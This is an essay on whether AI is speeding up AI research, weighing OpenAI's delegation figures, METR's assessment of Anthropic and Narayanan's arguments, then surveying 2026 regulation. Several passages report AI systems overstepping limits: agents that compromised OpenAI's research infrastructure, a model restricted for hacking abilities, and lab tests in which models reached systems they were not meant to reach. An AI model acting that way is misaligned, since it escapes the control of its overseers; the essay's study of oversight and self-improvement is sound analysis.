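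AI's use inside the labs should also distinguish the two camps' forecasts sooner than any economic statistic. *AI 2027* predicts a sharp acceleration once AI takes over AI research, while Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in September 2025 that researchers were nowhere close to recursive self-improvement. Outsiders had little evidence for judging either claim until September to November 2026, when OpenAI published two sets of internal figures and METR published an assessment of Anthropic based on the company's own records.

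### What OpenAI's researchers hand to agents

OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (September 6, 2026) that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". It uses the term for a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

At the start of the year, the median OpenAI researcher used coding agents only modestly. By mid-August, the median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the heaviest users more than $7,000. Across the research organisation, agents were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this extra labour does not necessarily produce a proportional amount of science, since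 an agent can spend a day on an experiment nobody needed. Experiments per researcher reached a record in August, but OpenAI's computing power had also grown a lot, so the record does not show how much the agents contributed.

OpenAI also sorted the agents' output by type of work. Code made up most of it in January. By August every category had grown, especially technical help and monitoring of training runs, but high-level planning was still a tiny fraction. In his 2025 dialogue with Cotra, Narayanan had said that he would substantially change his views if AI companies let their own systems work with the authority of team leaders. OpenAI's agents had nothing like that authority, because people still set the priorities and decided which results to pursue.

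On November 18, OpenAI published a second report under the same main title, *Research acceleration* (2026). It includes a more useful measure, the share of delegated tasks that agents finish without any human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the results:

| Time a person would need | Success without help, March 2026 | Success without help, October 2026 |
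|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

These rates depend on what researchers choose to delegate as well as on what agents can do, as OpenAI itself cautioned. Suppose a researcher gives an agent 100 tasks in March and it completes 23. By October, the researcher has learned to recognise 50 tasks that the agent always fails and stops delegating them. The same agent, unimproved, now completes 23 of 50 tasks, or 46%. The rates could equally understate progress. OpenAI had found in September that researchers were delegating longer and more high-level tasks as agents improved.

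Success also varied widely by type of work. From August 1 to October 18, agents succeeded without help in 79% of cases when monitoring training runs for problems, but in only 25% when writing the code that runs finished models for users.

OpenAI also asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents. The median answer was 30% of their team's computing power or 40% of its staff. Anyone willing to give up 40% of the staff must believe that 60 people with agents achieve at least as much as 100 without them, which makes each person about 1.67 times as productive. The answer for computing power implies a factor of about 1.43 if results rise in proportion to computing power. Teams rarely lose 40% of their output when they lose 40% of their people, so the true figure is probably lower than 1.67. The question was also hypothetical, and the programmers in METR's first trial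 badly misjudged how much AI helped them.

### How a bottleneck limits the gain

As in programming, the overall gain in research depends on the work that AI leaves unchanged:

Overall speed-up = 1 ÷ (share unchanged + share accelerated ÷ its speed-up)

Suppose a project takes 100 days, and AI makes 80% of the work ten times faster. Those 80 days shrink to 8, but the other 20 are unchanged, so the project takes 28 days. The overall speed-up is 100 ÷ 28, or about 3.6.

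| What AI does | Length of the project | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Makes 80% of the work 10 times faster | 28 days | 3.6 |
| Makes 80% of the work 100 times faster | 20.8 days | 4.8 |
| Makes 80% of the work 10 times faster and the rest twice as fast | 18 days | 5.6 |

Even if AI made the 80% instant, the project would be at most five times faster. A modest improvement in the remaining work therefore helps more than another tenfold speedup of the part AI already does well. The unchanged work also takes up 71% of the shortened project, up from a fifth of the original. Discussing its own figures in September, OpenAI likewise warned that the tasks hardest to automate would take up more of researchers' effort, and that computing power might become a tighter limit.

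The formula assumes that researchers need the same mix of work as before. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, used a more detailed model to estimate how much AI speeds up Anthropic's researchers, though some of his colleagues disagree with his assumptions. One reader of his analysis worked through the strictest case, in which every result still needs the same proportions of coding and other work. If researchers spent half their time on other work, even instant coding could at most double their output. But researchers can change the proportions. When code takes almost no time to write, they can test an idea by building it instead of debating it for a week. That increases the maximum gain, although many of the extra ideas they test won't be worth testing.

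### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Anthropic reports automation differently from OpenAI. In September, its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed that AI companies publish how much of their research AI performs, how well people oversee the agents, and how the companies divide their computing power. Anthropic also published a chart of its own work by level of automation. Claude "leads" about a quarter of the company's research and development, according to *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026). Level 5 on the chart, which Narayanan takes to mean full autonomy on individual tasks, was still at 0%. In May, Claude had written 80% of the code Anthropic merged into its software, so AI's share of the code is a poor guide to its share of the research.

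A company could have AI lead all of its research without improving its models any faster. METR tried to measure directly how fast Anthropic's models were improving, and published the results on November 5 in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes METR's method. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked on the assessment from August 12 to October 29. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training, staff numbers and AI use. They did not try the unreleased models.

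METR's main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. METR compared how fast the scores of Anthropic's best models rose before and after October 2025. It included unreleased models, dating each from the day most employees could use it. Scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

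The interval leaves out much of the uncertainty because it allows for errors in each model's score but not for METR's choices about how to analyse the scores (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). With other assumptions about the difficulty of the benchmark tasks, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these versions fitted the data about equally well. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggested this could be because the index scored Anthropic's earlier models too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

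Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. They would not have been surprised if the true factor were near 1.3 or 3. They based this judgment partly on evidence that METR could not publish.

#### How much of it was AI

METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, and thought other factors had played a large part in late 2025. It was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training was not a cause. Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much of the acceleration was due to AI.

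An 80% share does not mean that AI does 80% of the research. Suppose progress went from a rate of 1 to a rate of 1.9. AI would then account for 80% of the extra 0.9, or 0.72, and without it the rate would have been 1.18. AI therefore made progress 1.9 ÷ 1.18, or about 1.6, times as fast as it would otherwise have been. The same calculation gives very different results across METR's range:

| Progress compared with the earlier rate | Rate without AI's contribution | Speed-up due to AI |
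|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 1.02 | 1.08 |
| 1.4 | 1.08 | 1.30 |
| 1.9 | 1.18 | 1.61 |
| 2.9 | 1.38 | 2.10 |

The middle rows are close to what OpenAI's researchers implied with their hypothetical trades. But the 80% is a judgment, and a new method invented by people can change the slope of the index just as much. Epoch AI finds that the best scores have risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning training. This 2.3-fold difference began before agents could do much research.

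Anthropic's employees felt a far greater speed-up in their own work, saying in informal Slack polls that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster on average. METR gave these polls little weight, but a bottleneck could reconcile them with progress at twice the earlier rate. If AI made part of the company's research 12 times faster and left the rest unchanged, the overall speed-up would be twofold if the unchanged part was about 45% of the original work. Waiting for training runs could account for some of that 45%, and it would limit the benefit of running more experiments. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now tried far more of them.

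Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report that METR found no bottleneck, such as a shortage of data or computing power, holding back Anthropic's progress. This doesn't contradict the bottleneck calculation, since a fixed step can limit the gain from AI without stopping progress. METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions by itself to the most important parts of training a model, though researchers described "signs of life" that suggested to them it soon might.

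#### The missing evidence

Readers can't check the assessment's central conclusion. Anthropic could remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including intermediate measurements, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers speed up. METR said much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled the question. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed with many of METR's conclusions and acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

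Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it split its computing power between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached any conclusion. That split was one of three things the company had proposed in September that AI companies publish.

Salvaggio (2026) notes in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* that METR has close ties to the industry it monitors and that Anthropic was then about to sell shares to the public at a hoped-for valuation of $1.4 trillion. Anthropic would benefit if investors believed its technology was improving itself. METR took no payment but used Anthropic's models for free. One member of its team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed that member's work.

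Anthropic's public statements were more cautious than its private ones, which makes hype a less convincing explanation. Brinsa recounts that its public report in August described a considerable speed-up from AI, but one of less than twofold. Its private report gave a central estimate just below 2, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that report. Anthropic thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

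### Ahead of schedule or far behind it

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, thinks METR's result puts progress several months ahead of *AI 2027*. His *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) adds that a simple extrapolation would bring full recursive self-improvement in less than a year. He notes that the public models alone could still fit one sudden jump followed by the old rate of progress, but that this explanation is much harder to defend with the unreleased models included. Adding recent unreleased models raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to about 1.9.

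In the *AI 2027* scenario, AI makes algorithmic research 50% faster in early 2026, about twice as fast by late in the year, and three times as fast in January 2027. These figures exclude the effect of larger training runs, which METR's index includes. To adjust for this, we assume that without AI's help, half of progress would come from more computing power and half from better algorithms, and that AI speeds up only the algorithms. METR's main estimate of 1.9 would then mean that AI made algorithmic progress about 2.2 times as fast, which is on schedule or slightly early for October 2026. The estimate of 1.4 would mean about 1.6 times, close to the scenario's level for early 2026 and therefore more than half a year late.

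Mowshowitz's "several months ahead" is a reasonable reading of the main estimate, but not of the whole range. Even so, some specialists had expected much less. Mowshowitz cites Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who forecast a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026, and says METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration.

Dwarkesh Patel, the podcaster who had interviewed Erdil and Besiroglu about their long timelines, shortened his own. Earlier in 2026 he would have put superintelligence most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), he expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. His evidence included METR's finding and the wave of AI results in mathematics. The comparison with mathematics works best if most AI research is also easy to check.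 A lower error rate on a benchmark is easy to check, but it usually isn't easy to check whether a research question was worth asking. The agents in the CRUX study failed badly at choosing and developing research ideas.

#### Naam's comparison

The futurist and novelist Ramez Naam uses data from inside OpenAI and Google to reach almost the opposite conclusion. He takes the score of each company's models on the Epoch Capabilities Index and converts it into the METR time horizon (the length of tasks that agents can complete) that usually goes with that score. He then divides this estimate by the time horizon the company observes on its own work. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark estimate was 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google. The time horizons in *AI 2027* were 111 and 114 times too long, respectively.

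Naam also estimates that the strongest models should have had an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours on September 1. He calculates that this is 133 times OpenAI's central figure and 177 times Google's, which implies internal horizons of about 12 and 9 minutes. These are surprisingly short for companies whose agents sometimes work for days.

OpenAI's published success rates make such a short horizon plausible. METR's formula for time horizons can turn two success rates into a rough curve, if three and six hours stand for the two ranges of task length. The curve gives these horizons:

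| Measure | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% success | 54 minutes | 2 hours 21 minutes |
| 80% success | 13 minutes | 17 minutes |

The 17-minute estimate is close to Naam's 12, even though the method behind it is much cruder. The table also helps explain why people disagree about the pace of progress. The 50% horizon doubled about every five months, which is fast, but the 80% horizon hardly changed. Naam also finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than benchmark trends imply or *AI 2027* predicts. The 80% figures in the table are less certain because both lie far outside the range of task lengths used to estimate them.

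Naam answers three objections to his comparison. One is that the Epoch index may be the wrong starting point, since converting a score into a time horizon adds error. That error could change the factors of 33 and 41, but his comparison with *AI 2027* uses the scenario's own predictions and finds an even larger gap, so a better index would not make the scenario accurate.

Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google. Naam uses little or no data from Anthropic because the company has published nothing as detailed as OpenAI has. He calls this lack of detail irresponsible for a company that expects AI to double its pace of progress soon. Anthropic would need a lead of roughly 18 months to close the factor-of-33 gap, given that time horizons on METR's tasks double about every 3.6 months. OpenAI's and Anthropic's best models are close together at the top of Epoch's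 index, so an 18-month lead is hard to believe.

The objection about impossible tasks is stronger. METR chooses tasks that somebody can complete, but a researcher may give an agent a job that nobody could finish, because a file is missing or the idea doesn't work. If 15% of the tasks at OpenAI were like this, even a perfect agent would succeed only 85% of the time, and an 80% horizon would require it to complete about 94% of the possible tasks. When the impossible tasks are excluded from the rough curve, the 80% horizon rises from 18 minutes in March to 36 in October. That is still far below the benchmark estimate, but the horizon now doubles in seven months instead of barely growing. The objection therefore weakens Naam's claim that the internal horizon is growing slowly more than his claim that it is short.

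OpenAI's measure is also demanding because it counts a task as a success only if the agent completes it without help. If an agent works for three hours, asks one question and then finishes correctly, the task does not count, even though the researcher has saved most of an afternoon. In the first half of 2026, OpenAI found at least one human intervention in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. People who supervise unreliable agents can therefore make faster progress long before the agents can work alone.

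Naam and METR could both be right, because Naam measures how long agents can work reliably without supervision, while METR measures how fast models improve when people and agents work together. If both are roughly correct, *AI 2027* was about right on the speed of progress in late 2026 but greatly overestimated how independently the agents producing it would work. Its later chapters depend on that independence, because speed-ups of ten times or more are impossible while people still have to correct most half-day tasks.

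### Narayanan's chain from delegation to explosion

In late September, Narayanan responded to people who saw Anthropic's automation chart as a sign of an approaching intelligence explosion. The mathematician I. J. Good introduced that idea in 1965, arguing that a machine better than people at everything could also design better machines. Narayanan listed six things that people often confuse, in order from handing tasks to AI to an intelligence explosion, and said that none amounts to the next.

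| Inference that Narayanan rejects | Data that can test it by December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Delegating tasks means automating them | OpenAI's rates of success without help |
| Automating tasks means automating the process | OpenAI's breakdown of agents' work, Anthropic's chart, the CRUX study |
| Automating the process means faster progress | METR's estimate, but only for partial automation |
| Faster progress means recursive self-improvement | Too early, since this needs estimates over several years |
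| Recursive self-improvement means an intelligence explosion | None |

#### Tasks and the process around them

OpenAI's data support Narayanan on delegation. Its researchers delegate a great deal to agents, but in October the agents failed or needed help on 54% of the two-to-four-hour tasks they received, down from 77% in March. Narayanan's argument doesn't depend on the agents continuing to struggle. He said the weaknesses in creativity and judgment that his group had found might soon disappear, and he set them aside for the sake of argument.

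He expects the gap between automating tasks and automating the whole process to last longer. He thinks AI can take over anything that people understand well enough to specify as a task, while people will do the essential but hard-to-formalise work between tasks. This view is consistent with the small amount of planning that OpenAI's agents do, the 0% at Level 5, and METR's finding about the most important parts of training. The trend fits his view less well. Benjamin Todd extrapolated Anthropic's chart and estimated that Claude would lead the company's research in mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year.

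Todd's extrapolation assumes that the last tasks will be no harder to automate than the first, and the bottleneck calculation shows how much depends on those last tasks. Narayanan predicts that even complete automation of tasks would bring no sudden change. His precedent is software engineering, where many teams now have AI write nearly all their code. Those teams release software moderately faster, but the benefit to users is unclear and the engineers still have their jobs.

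#### Faster progress

If the precedent holds, AI will speed up research at the AI labs only modestly too. Narayanan gave a more general reason for doubt, which he calls the production-progress paradox. Individual scientists have become more productive, while science as a whole has slowed by most measures. AI could make this worse if everyone consults similar models and ends up with similar ideas. He thought it was too early to know whether this effect would hurt the companies that rely most on AI in their research.

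METR's assessment, published about six weeks later, is the strongest evidence against this part of his argument. Progress at Anthropic seems to have roughly doubled, probably mostly because of AI, even though AI leads only about a quarter of the research. He is right that the links in the chain shouldn't be confused with one another. But faster progress didn't require automating the whole process, so anyone who reads the chain as a series of barriers that AI must pass in order will expect the acceleration too late.

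He still has a reasonable defence. The index measures performance on well-specified tasks, and Narayanan warned that people optimise what they can measure because they recognise real progress only in retrospect. METR itself considered the link between benchmark scores and broader ability uncertain, and Kinniment and colleagues reported two weeks later that the abilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. Anthropic may have doubled its speed at improving the abilities that benchmarks measure but sped up much less elsewhere.

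#### From acceleration to self-improvement

Recursive self-improvement requires a speed-up that keeps growing, so a single acceleration does not establish it, even if AI caused the acceleration. If METR measures progress again in October 2027 and still finds about twice the rate of 2024 and 2025, AI would have given research a lasting but limited boost. If progress has reached four times that rate, AI's effect on its own development is probably compounding.

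Narayanan and Kapoor's September 2025 statement that researchers were "nowhere close" to recursive self-improvement looks weaker now than when they made it. Nobody has achieved recursive self-improvement, so the statement was not false at the time. But if METR is right about AI's share, the first part of the self-improvement loop was working strongly within about a year. The phrase would be hard to defend for December 2026. Narayanan and Kapoor also seem to take the possibility more seriously now, since their new research organisation's agenda begins with measuring progress toward self-improvement.

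Narayanan regards people's remaining role as a safeguard as well as a limit. He thinks they can stay in control without checking every task as long as they intervene at enough points, and that a fully closed loop could end that control. OpenAI's experience in the summer shows that people could still stop a line of research quickly. On July 20, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, the company shut down the service it used for training and paused reinforcement learning on its newest models for two weeks. In August it restricted a model called Astra because of possible hacking abilities. Computing power for that class of models fell by 59% in a week, but the total amount of research hardly changed, because researchers moved most of their experiments to other models, which made up for about 85% of the decline.

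#### From self-improvement to an explosion

A loop that feeds on itself can produce very different kinds of growth. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) examines the mathematics and finds that the most extreme kind, growth to an infinite level in a finite time, is harder to reach than recent economic models suggest. It can happen only if the generation time, which is how long one trip around the loop takes, rapidly approaches zero.

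If the first new generation of AI takes 12 months to build and each later one takes half as long as the one before, the total never exceeds 24 months, so an unlimited number of generations would arrive within two years. But if a training run can never take less than three months, the fourth generation arrives at month 24 and four more follow each year. If every generation doubled some measure of ability, that measure would still grow sixteenfold a year, far faster than any firm has ever reorganised.

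The slow forecast could therefore still be wrong even without a mathematical explosion. Narayanan relies more on his argument that the bottlenecks are outside the labs. Data from inside a lab can't test that argument, because it is about what happens after the models are released.

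## How governments and regulators have responded

Narayanan places the main bottlenecks outside the labs, and government rules are among the most visible. In their 2025 essay, he and Kapoor write that existing regulation, legal liability and professional norms slow AI wherever mistakes are dangerous. They advise governments to build resilience and avoid drastic measures designed for a superintelligence.

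Narayanan and Kapoor's description of AI can be scored as a forecast, but their policy advice can't. Advice may be good even if every government ignores it, and people can reach the same advice from opposite premises. For example, *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critique on LessWrong, argues that Narayanan and Kapoor's policy conclusions may be correct precisely because AI isn't normal, since a country must not slow its own defences while its adversaries speed up their attacks.

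### Where rules were the limit

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has to clear most software that diagnoses patients before a company can sell it. The Cato Institute, a think tank that favours less regulation, estimates that this costs tens of millions of dollars for a complex device that needs clinical trials. The review can take up to a year, by which time newer models may have made the product outdated. Cato argues that the expense and delay push developers towards the few areas of health care that Congress has exempted. If so, a count of approvals understates the effect of the rules, because it leaves out products that developers never tried to build.

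Approvals are common, though. Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) counted close to 900 cleared devices that use AI or machine learning. Most qualify because they resemble a product already on the market, a route that seldom requires a new trial. Hospitals were still slow to use them because they had too little information to judge what to buy. Participants in a Stanford workshop wanted companies to share more about their test data and performance during clearance. A stricter disclosure rule might therefore speed up adoption.

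Hospitals can also test products themselves, but Harvard Gazette's *AI is speeding into healthcare. Who should regulate it?* (2026) notes that this is expensive and that some hospitals can't do it. The cost of testing is therefore a separate bottleneck that remains after regulators approve a product.

Some of the delay comes from medicine itself. A Swedish trial of AI in breast-cancer screening began enrolling women in April 2021, and interim results in 2023 showed that AI cut radiologists' reading workload by 44%. But the researchers also needed to know whether AI missed cancers that would appear before the next screening. They had to wait for those cancers to appear, and no change in the law could have shortened that wait. Gommers and colleagues published the full results in *The Lancet* in January 2026, showing that AI had found more cancers with no more false alarms. By then, the software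 that read the first scans was more than four years old.

Self-driving cars are a cleaner test because American states have such different rules. In 2017 Texas allowed driverless cars on its roads and stopped its cities from adding restrictions. The public could first ride in one in Austin at the end of 2022, when General Motors' subsidiary Cruise began a service there. Alphabet's Waymo followed in March 2025. So for about five years the cars were legal but not good or cheap enough for a public service. Regulators did stop Cruise in California in October 2023, but only after one of its cars had dragged an injured pedestrian along the road.

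Since then, the main limit on self-driving cars has shifted from the technology to the rules, as one would expect if removing one bottleneck exposes the next. Waymo's researchers reported in 2025 that in 56.7 million miles without a driver, its cars had 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries than human drivers would have had. The researchers were assessing their own employer's product, but the margin is large. Even so, in February 2026 Governor Kathy Hochul of New York withdrew a plan to allow commercial robotaxis outside New York City because it lacked support in the legislature. Kapoor and colleagues now cite resistance to self-driving cars as a case of people protecting the status quo against a safer technology.

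In legal services, regulation has affected who can use AI more than whether it is used at all. Most American states let only licensed lawyers give legal advice. In January 2023 the start-up DoNotPay dropped a plan to have an AI coach a defendant in traffic court through an earpiece, after its founder said that bar officials had threatened him with prosecution. But the product might have failed anyway because of poor performance. In 2024 the company agreed to pay $193,000 to settle a Federal Trade Commission complaint that it had never tested whether its "robot lawyer" matched a human one.

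Licensed lawyers face no such ban. The American Bar Association advised them in July 2024 that they could use generative AI if they understood its limits, checked its work and kept clients' information confidential. They are liable for its mistakes. In June 2023, a judge imposed a $5,000 fine on two New York lawyers over a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had invented. The rules therefore let law firms use AI but hold back cheap products for people who can't afford a lawyer, though those people can still ask an ordinary chatbot.

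Narayanan and Kapoor's description fits all three fields, but law and regulation were the tightest limit only some of the time. The fit earns them modest credit, since *AI 2027* also predicted that industries would hand work over to AI gradually until much stronger systems arrived. The Swedish trial is the hardest of these examples to reconcile with the fast view. A much more capable AI might persuade a legislature or pass a bar exam, but the trial would still take two years to show which women fell ill, unless regulators accepted a simulation instead.

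### New rules for the most advanced AI

Most of the recent laws and agreements about frontier AI, meaning the most capable models, require developers to disclose what they are doing. Few of them prevent anyone from releasing or using a model, and little in them concerns hospitals or courts.

| Measure | What it does | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Large developers publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days; whistleblowers get protection | In force since January 2026 |
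| New York's RAISE Act | Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours | Takes effect on January 1, 2027 |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Similar duties, plus annual independent audits | Signed in July 2026; takes effect at the start of 2027, audits from 2028 |
| European Union's AI Act | Bans some uses and sets duties for general-purpose models and high-risk uses | Partly in force since February 2025 |
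| US executive order of June 2026 | Asks companies to give the government early access to models | Signed; participation is voluntary |
| White House accord | Companies set up internal controls, audits and board oversight | Signed on September 29, 2026; voluntary |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Outlaws superintelligent AI and pauses advanced development | Introduced in Congress in September 2026 |
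| Britain's "Manchester Compact" | Countries agree on human oversight, disclosure and independent checks | Proposed on November 30, 2026 |

The state laws are the only binding American rules in the table. New York's maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, according to *New York RAISE Act*, a November article by the news site The Paypers. At $65 billion a year, Anthropic earns that in about eight minutes, so the law has to work mainly through publicity. Illinois's law is the first state law to require annual independent audits of frontier AI developers, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

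The White House has proposed a national framework that would override state AI laws and create no new regulator, according to a machine-written summary in AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026).

The US federal government has relied on voluntary review of AI models. In May 2026, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let a Commerce Department centre evaluate early versions of their models before release (GigaLaw, *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*). President Trump then cancelled the signing of a broader order because he disliked the text, saying he didn't want to do anything to "get in the way" of America's lead (Fortune, 2026). On June 2 he signed a lighter version, which cut the period for voluntary review from 90 days to 30 (Semafor, *Trump signs AI order after delay*, 2026). The details were still secret in September, when a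 coalition letter published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) asked Trump to release the framework behind the order.

The September accord promises more, but for now it creates no legal duty. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI agreed to four layers of protection. They will monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an outside auditor to check it again, and have an independent board committee oversee the other three layers. Trump called the accord morally binding. The accord states that it may eventually make sense to turn these measures into law.

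In December the companies set deadlines, which Stan (2026) lists in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. The internal team, the auditor and a timetable for technical controls are due by December 31. Minimum internal standards are due by January 31, 2027, and the companies "aim" to have held a board committee meeting by then. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could meet the auditor deadline by signing a contract on December 31, so meeting the deadlines will be little evidence that the audits are any good.

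Europe has the broadest AI law but has struggled to keep to its schedule. The AI Act's bans on a few uses, such as social scoring, applied from February 2025, and its duties for general-purpose models from August 2025. The rules for high-risk uses were due in August 2026. In November 2025, with technical standards running late, the European Commission proposed delaying the high-risk rules until December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and until August 2028 for AI inside products such as medical devices. Regulatory delays let AI spread with fewer restrictions, so slow institutions don't always hold back diffusion.

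Only the proposed American ban takes superintelligence as its starting point. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced it, and *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026), an article in the magazine Reason, explains that the bill would also outlaw systems with certain "precursor" traits and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, warned when he announced the compact that AI might soon improve itself without human direction. But he proposed principles for other countries to discuss during Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, and indicated that these should come before a British AI law.

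### Normal policy by Kapoor and Narayanan's own test

In May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan offered three criteria for judging such measures in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* They ask whether an intervention restricts people because of harms that have not yet happened, whether it burdens someone other than the person who would do the harm, such as a company whose product a criminal might misuse, and whether it bypasses the normal process of government, for example through an emergency declaration. The more of these criteria an intervention meets, the more extraordinary they consider it.

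By this test, governments have mostly treated AI as a normal technology. The state laws anticipate harm, but they passed through legislatures and mainly require paperwork. The accord and the June order bypassed Congress, but both are voluntary. In May, Kapoor and Narayanan placed a rumoured order on voluntary evaluations low on their scale, and thought such evaluations could give defenders time to prepare. The superintelligence ban, which is still only a bill, has the first feature in full and arguably the second.

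Kapoor and Narayanan were alarmed that the government had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which they saw as an example of government control over what AI companies may do. They consider export controls on advanced chips modest, since countries often restrict sensitive goods, but they doubt these controls keep dangerous capabilities out of reach for more than a few months.

That doubt is central to Kapoor and Narayanan's case for resilience. Nuclear non-proliferation was partly enforceable because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is very hard to get. They argue that AI has no such physical bottleneck, because its methods are well known and freely downloadable models are only months behind the best. Keeping dangerous abilities away from criminals would then require ever stricter controls, eventually including licences to publish a model. They want governments instead to help hospitals,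 schools and power grids find their own security holes, and to screen orders for synthetic DNA, which protects people whether or not an attacker used AI.

Governments have only partly followed this advice. The June order aimed to strengthen cybersecurity and protect critical infrastructure. But Kapoor and Narayanan complained in May that the federal government had taken no concrete action even on measures both camps supported, such as transparency and auditing. Seven months later, its response on auditing was a voluntary accord. Kapoor and Narayanan had warned that policymakers would either invest heavily in resilience or be forced into extraordinary measures. Neither had happened by December 2026, and since the warning has no date, it remains ungraded.

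Narayanan and Kapoor's advice has also shifted towards removing obstacles. Narayanan had already told policymakers to "promote diffusion" in his slides, but the 2025 essay put more weight on the stability that slow institutions provide. In November 2026, Kapoor and his co-authors criticised people who correctly identify a bottleneck, such as clinical trials, and stop there, and asked whether computer simulation could replace some of the testing. If governments took this advice, diffusion would be faster than the essay forecast.

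Mild policy is not evidence that AI is a normal technology, because governments could underreact to an abnormal technology just as they have overreacted to a normal one. As Kapoor and Narayanan recount, the American government once put export controls on encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who released some. Encryption later became an ordinary part of online shopping.

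### What *AI 2027* expected of governments

*AI 2027*, the fast scenario, also has the American government doing little by this date, although China's government begins to nationalise AI research in mid-2026. In late 2025, the leading American company reassures the government that its model will refuse malicious requests. In late 2026, the Pentagon quietly begins to hire the company for cyber work and research, but bureaucracy slows the process. The American government gets more involved in 2027, when, according to the scenario's summary, China steals the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and the American government finds out.

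The military forecast was roughly right about what would happen but put it too late. The Pentagon had awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to four AI companies by the summer of 2025. In May 2026 it announced agreements with eight companies to use their systems on classified networks, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026). The Pentagon made these deals openly and with many suppliers, whereas the scenario has one secretive company.

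The real public also knows more than the public in AI 2027, which learns how advanced and untrustworthy the company's AI has become only through a leak in October 2027. By the time of the accord, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all disclosed tests in which their models reached systems they were not supposed to, and Mascellino connects the accord's language on hacking to those disclosures. If governments intervene more heavily in 2027, they may be reacting to published incidents instead of a theft. American policy in December 2026 can still be read as largely matching AI 2027's forecast, but it is also consistent with the view of Narayanan and Kapoor, who never predicted drastic action and argued against it.

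### Regulating the loop

In late September 2026, commenting on Anthropic's chart of automated research, Narayanan named a target for regulation that the 2025 essay had not proposed. He was worried about a closed loop, in which AI improves AI without effective human involvement, and called it "a much more important and tractable target" than compute thresholds, superintelligence or thresholds based on harm.

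A compute threshold applies to any model whose training used more than a set number of arithmetic operations. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk above 10²⁵ operations, and California's law uses 10²⁶. In an April 2025 commentary, the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) preferred these thresholds for now, combined with other measures, because they are clear and easy to verify. But they don't account for how a company made a model. For example, a laboratory could let AI design and train ten successive models using 5 × 10²⁵ operations each without any of them crossing California's threshold.

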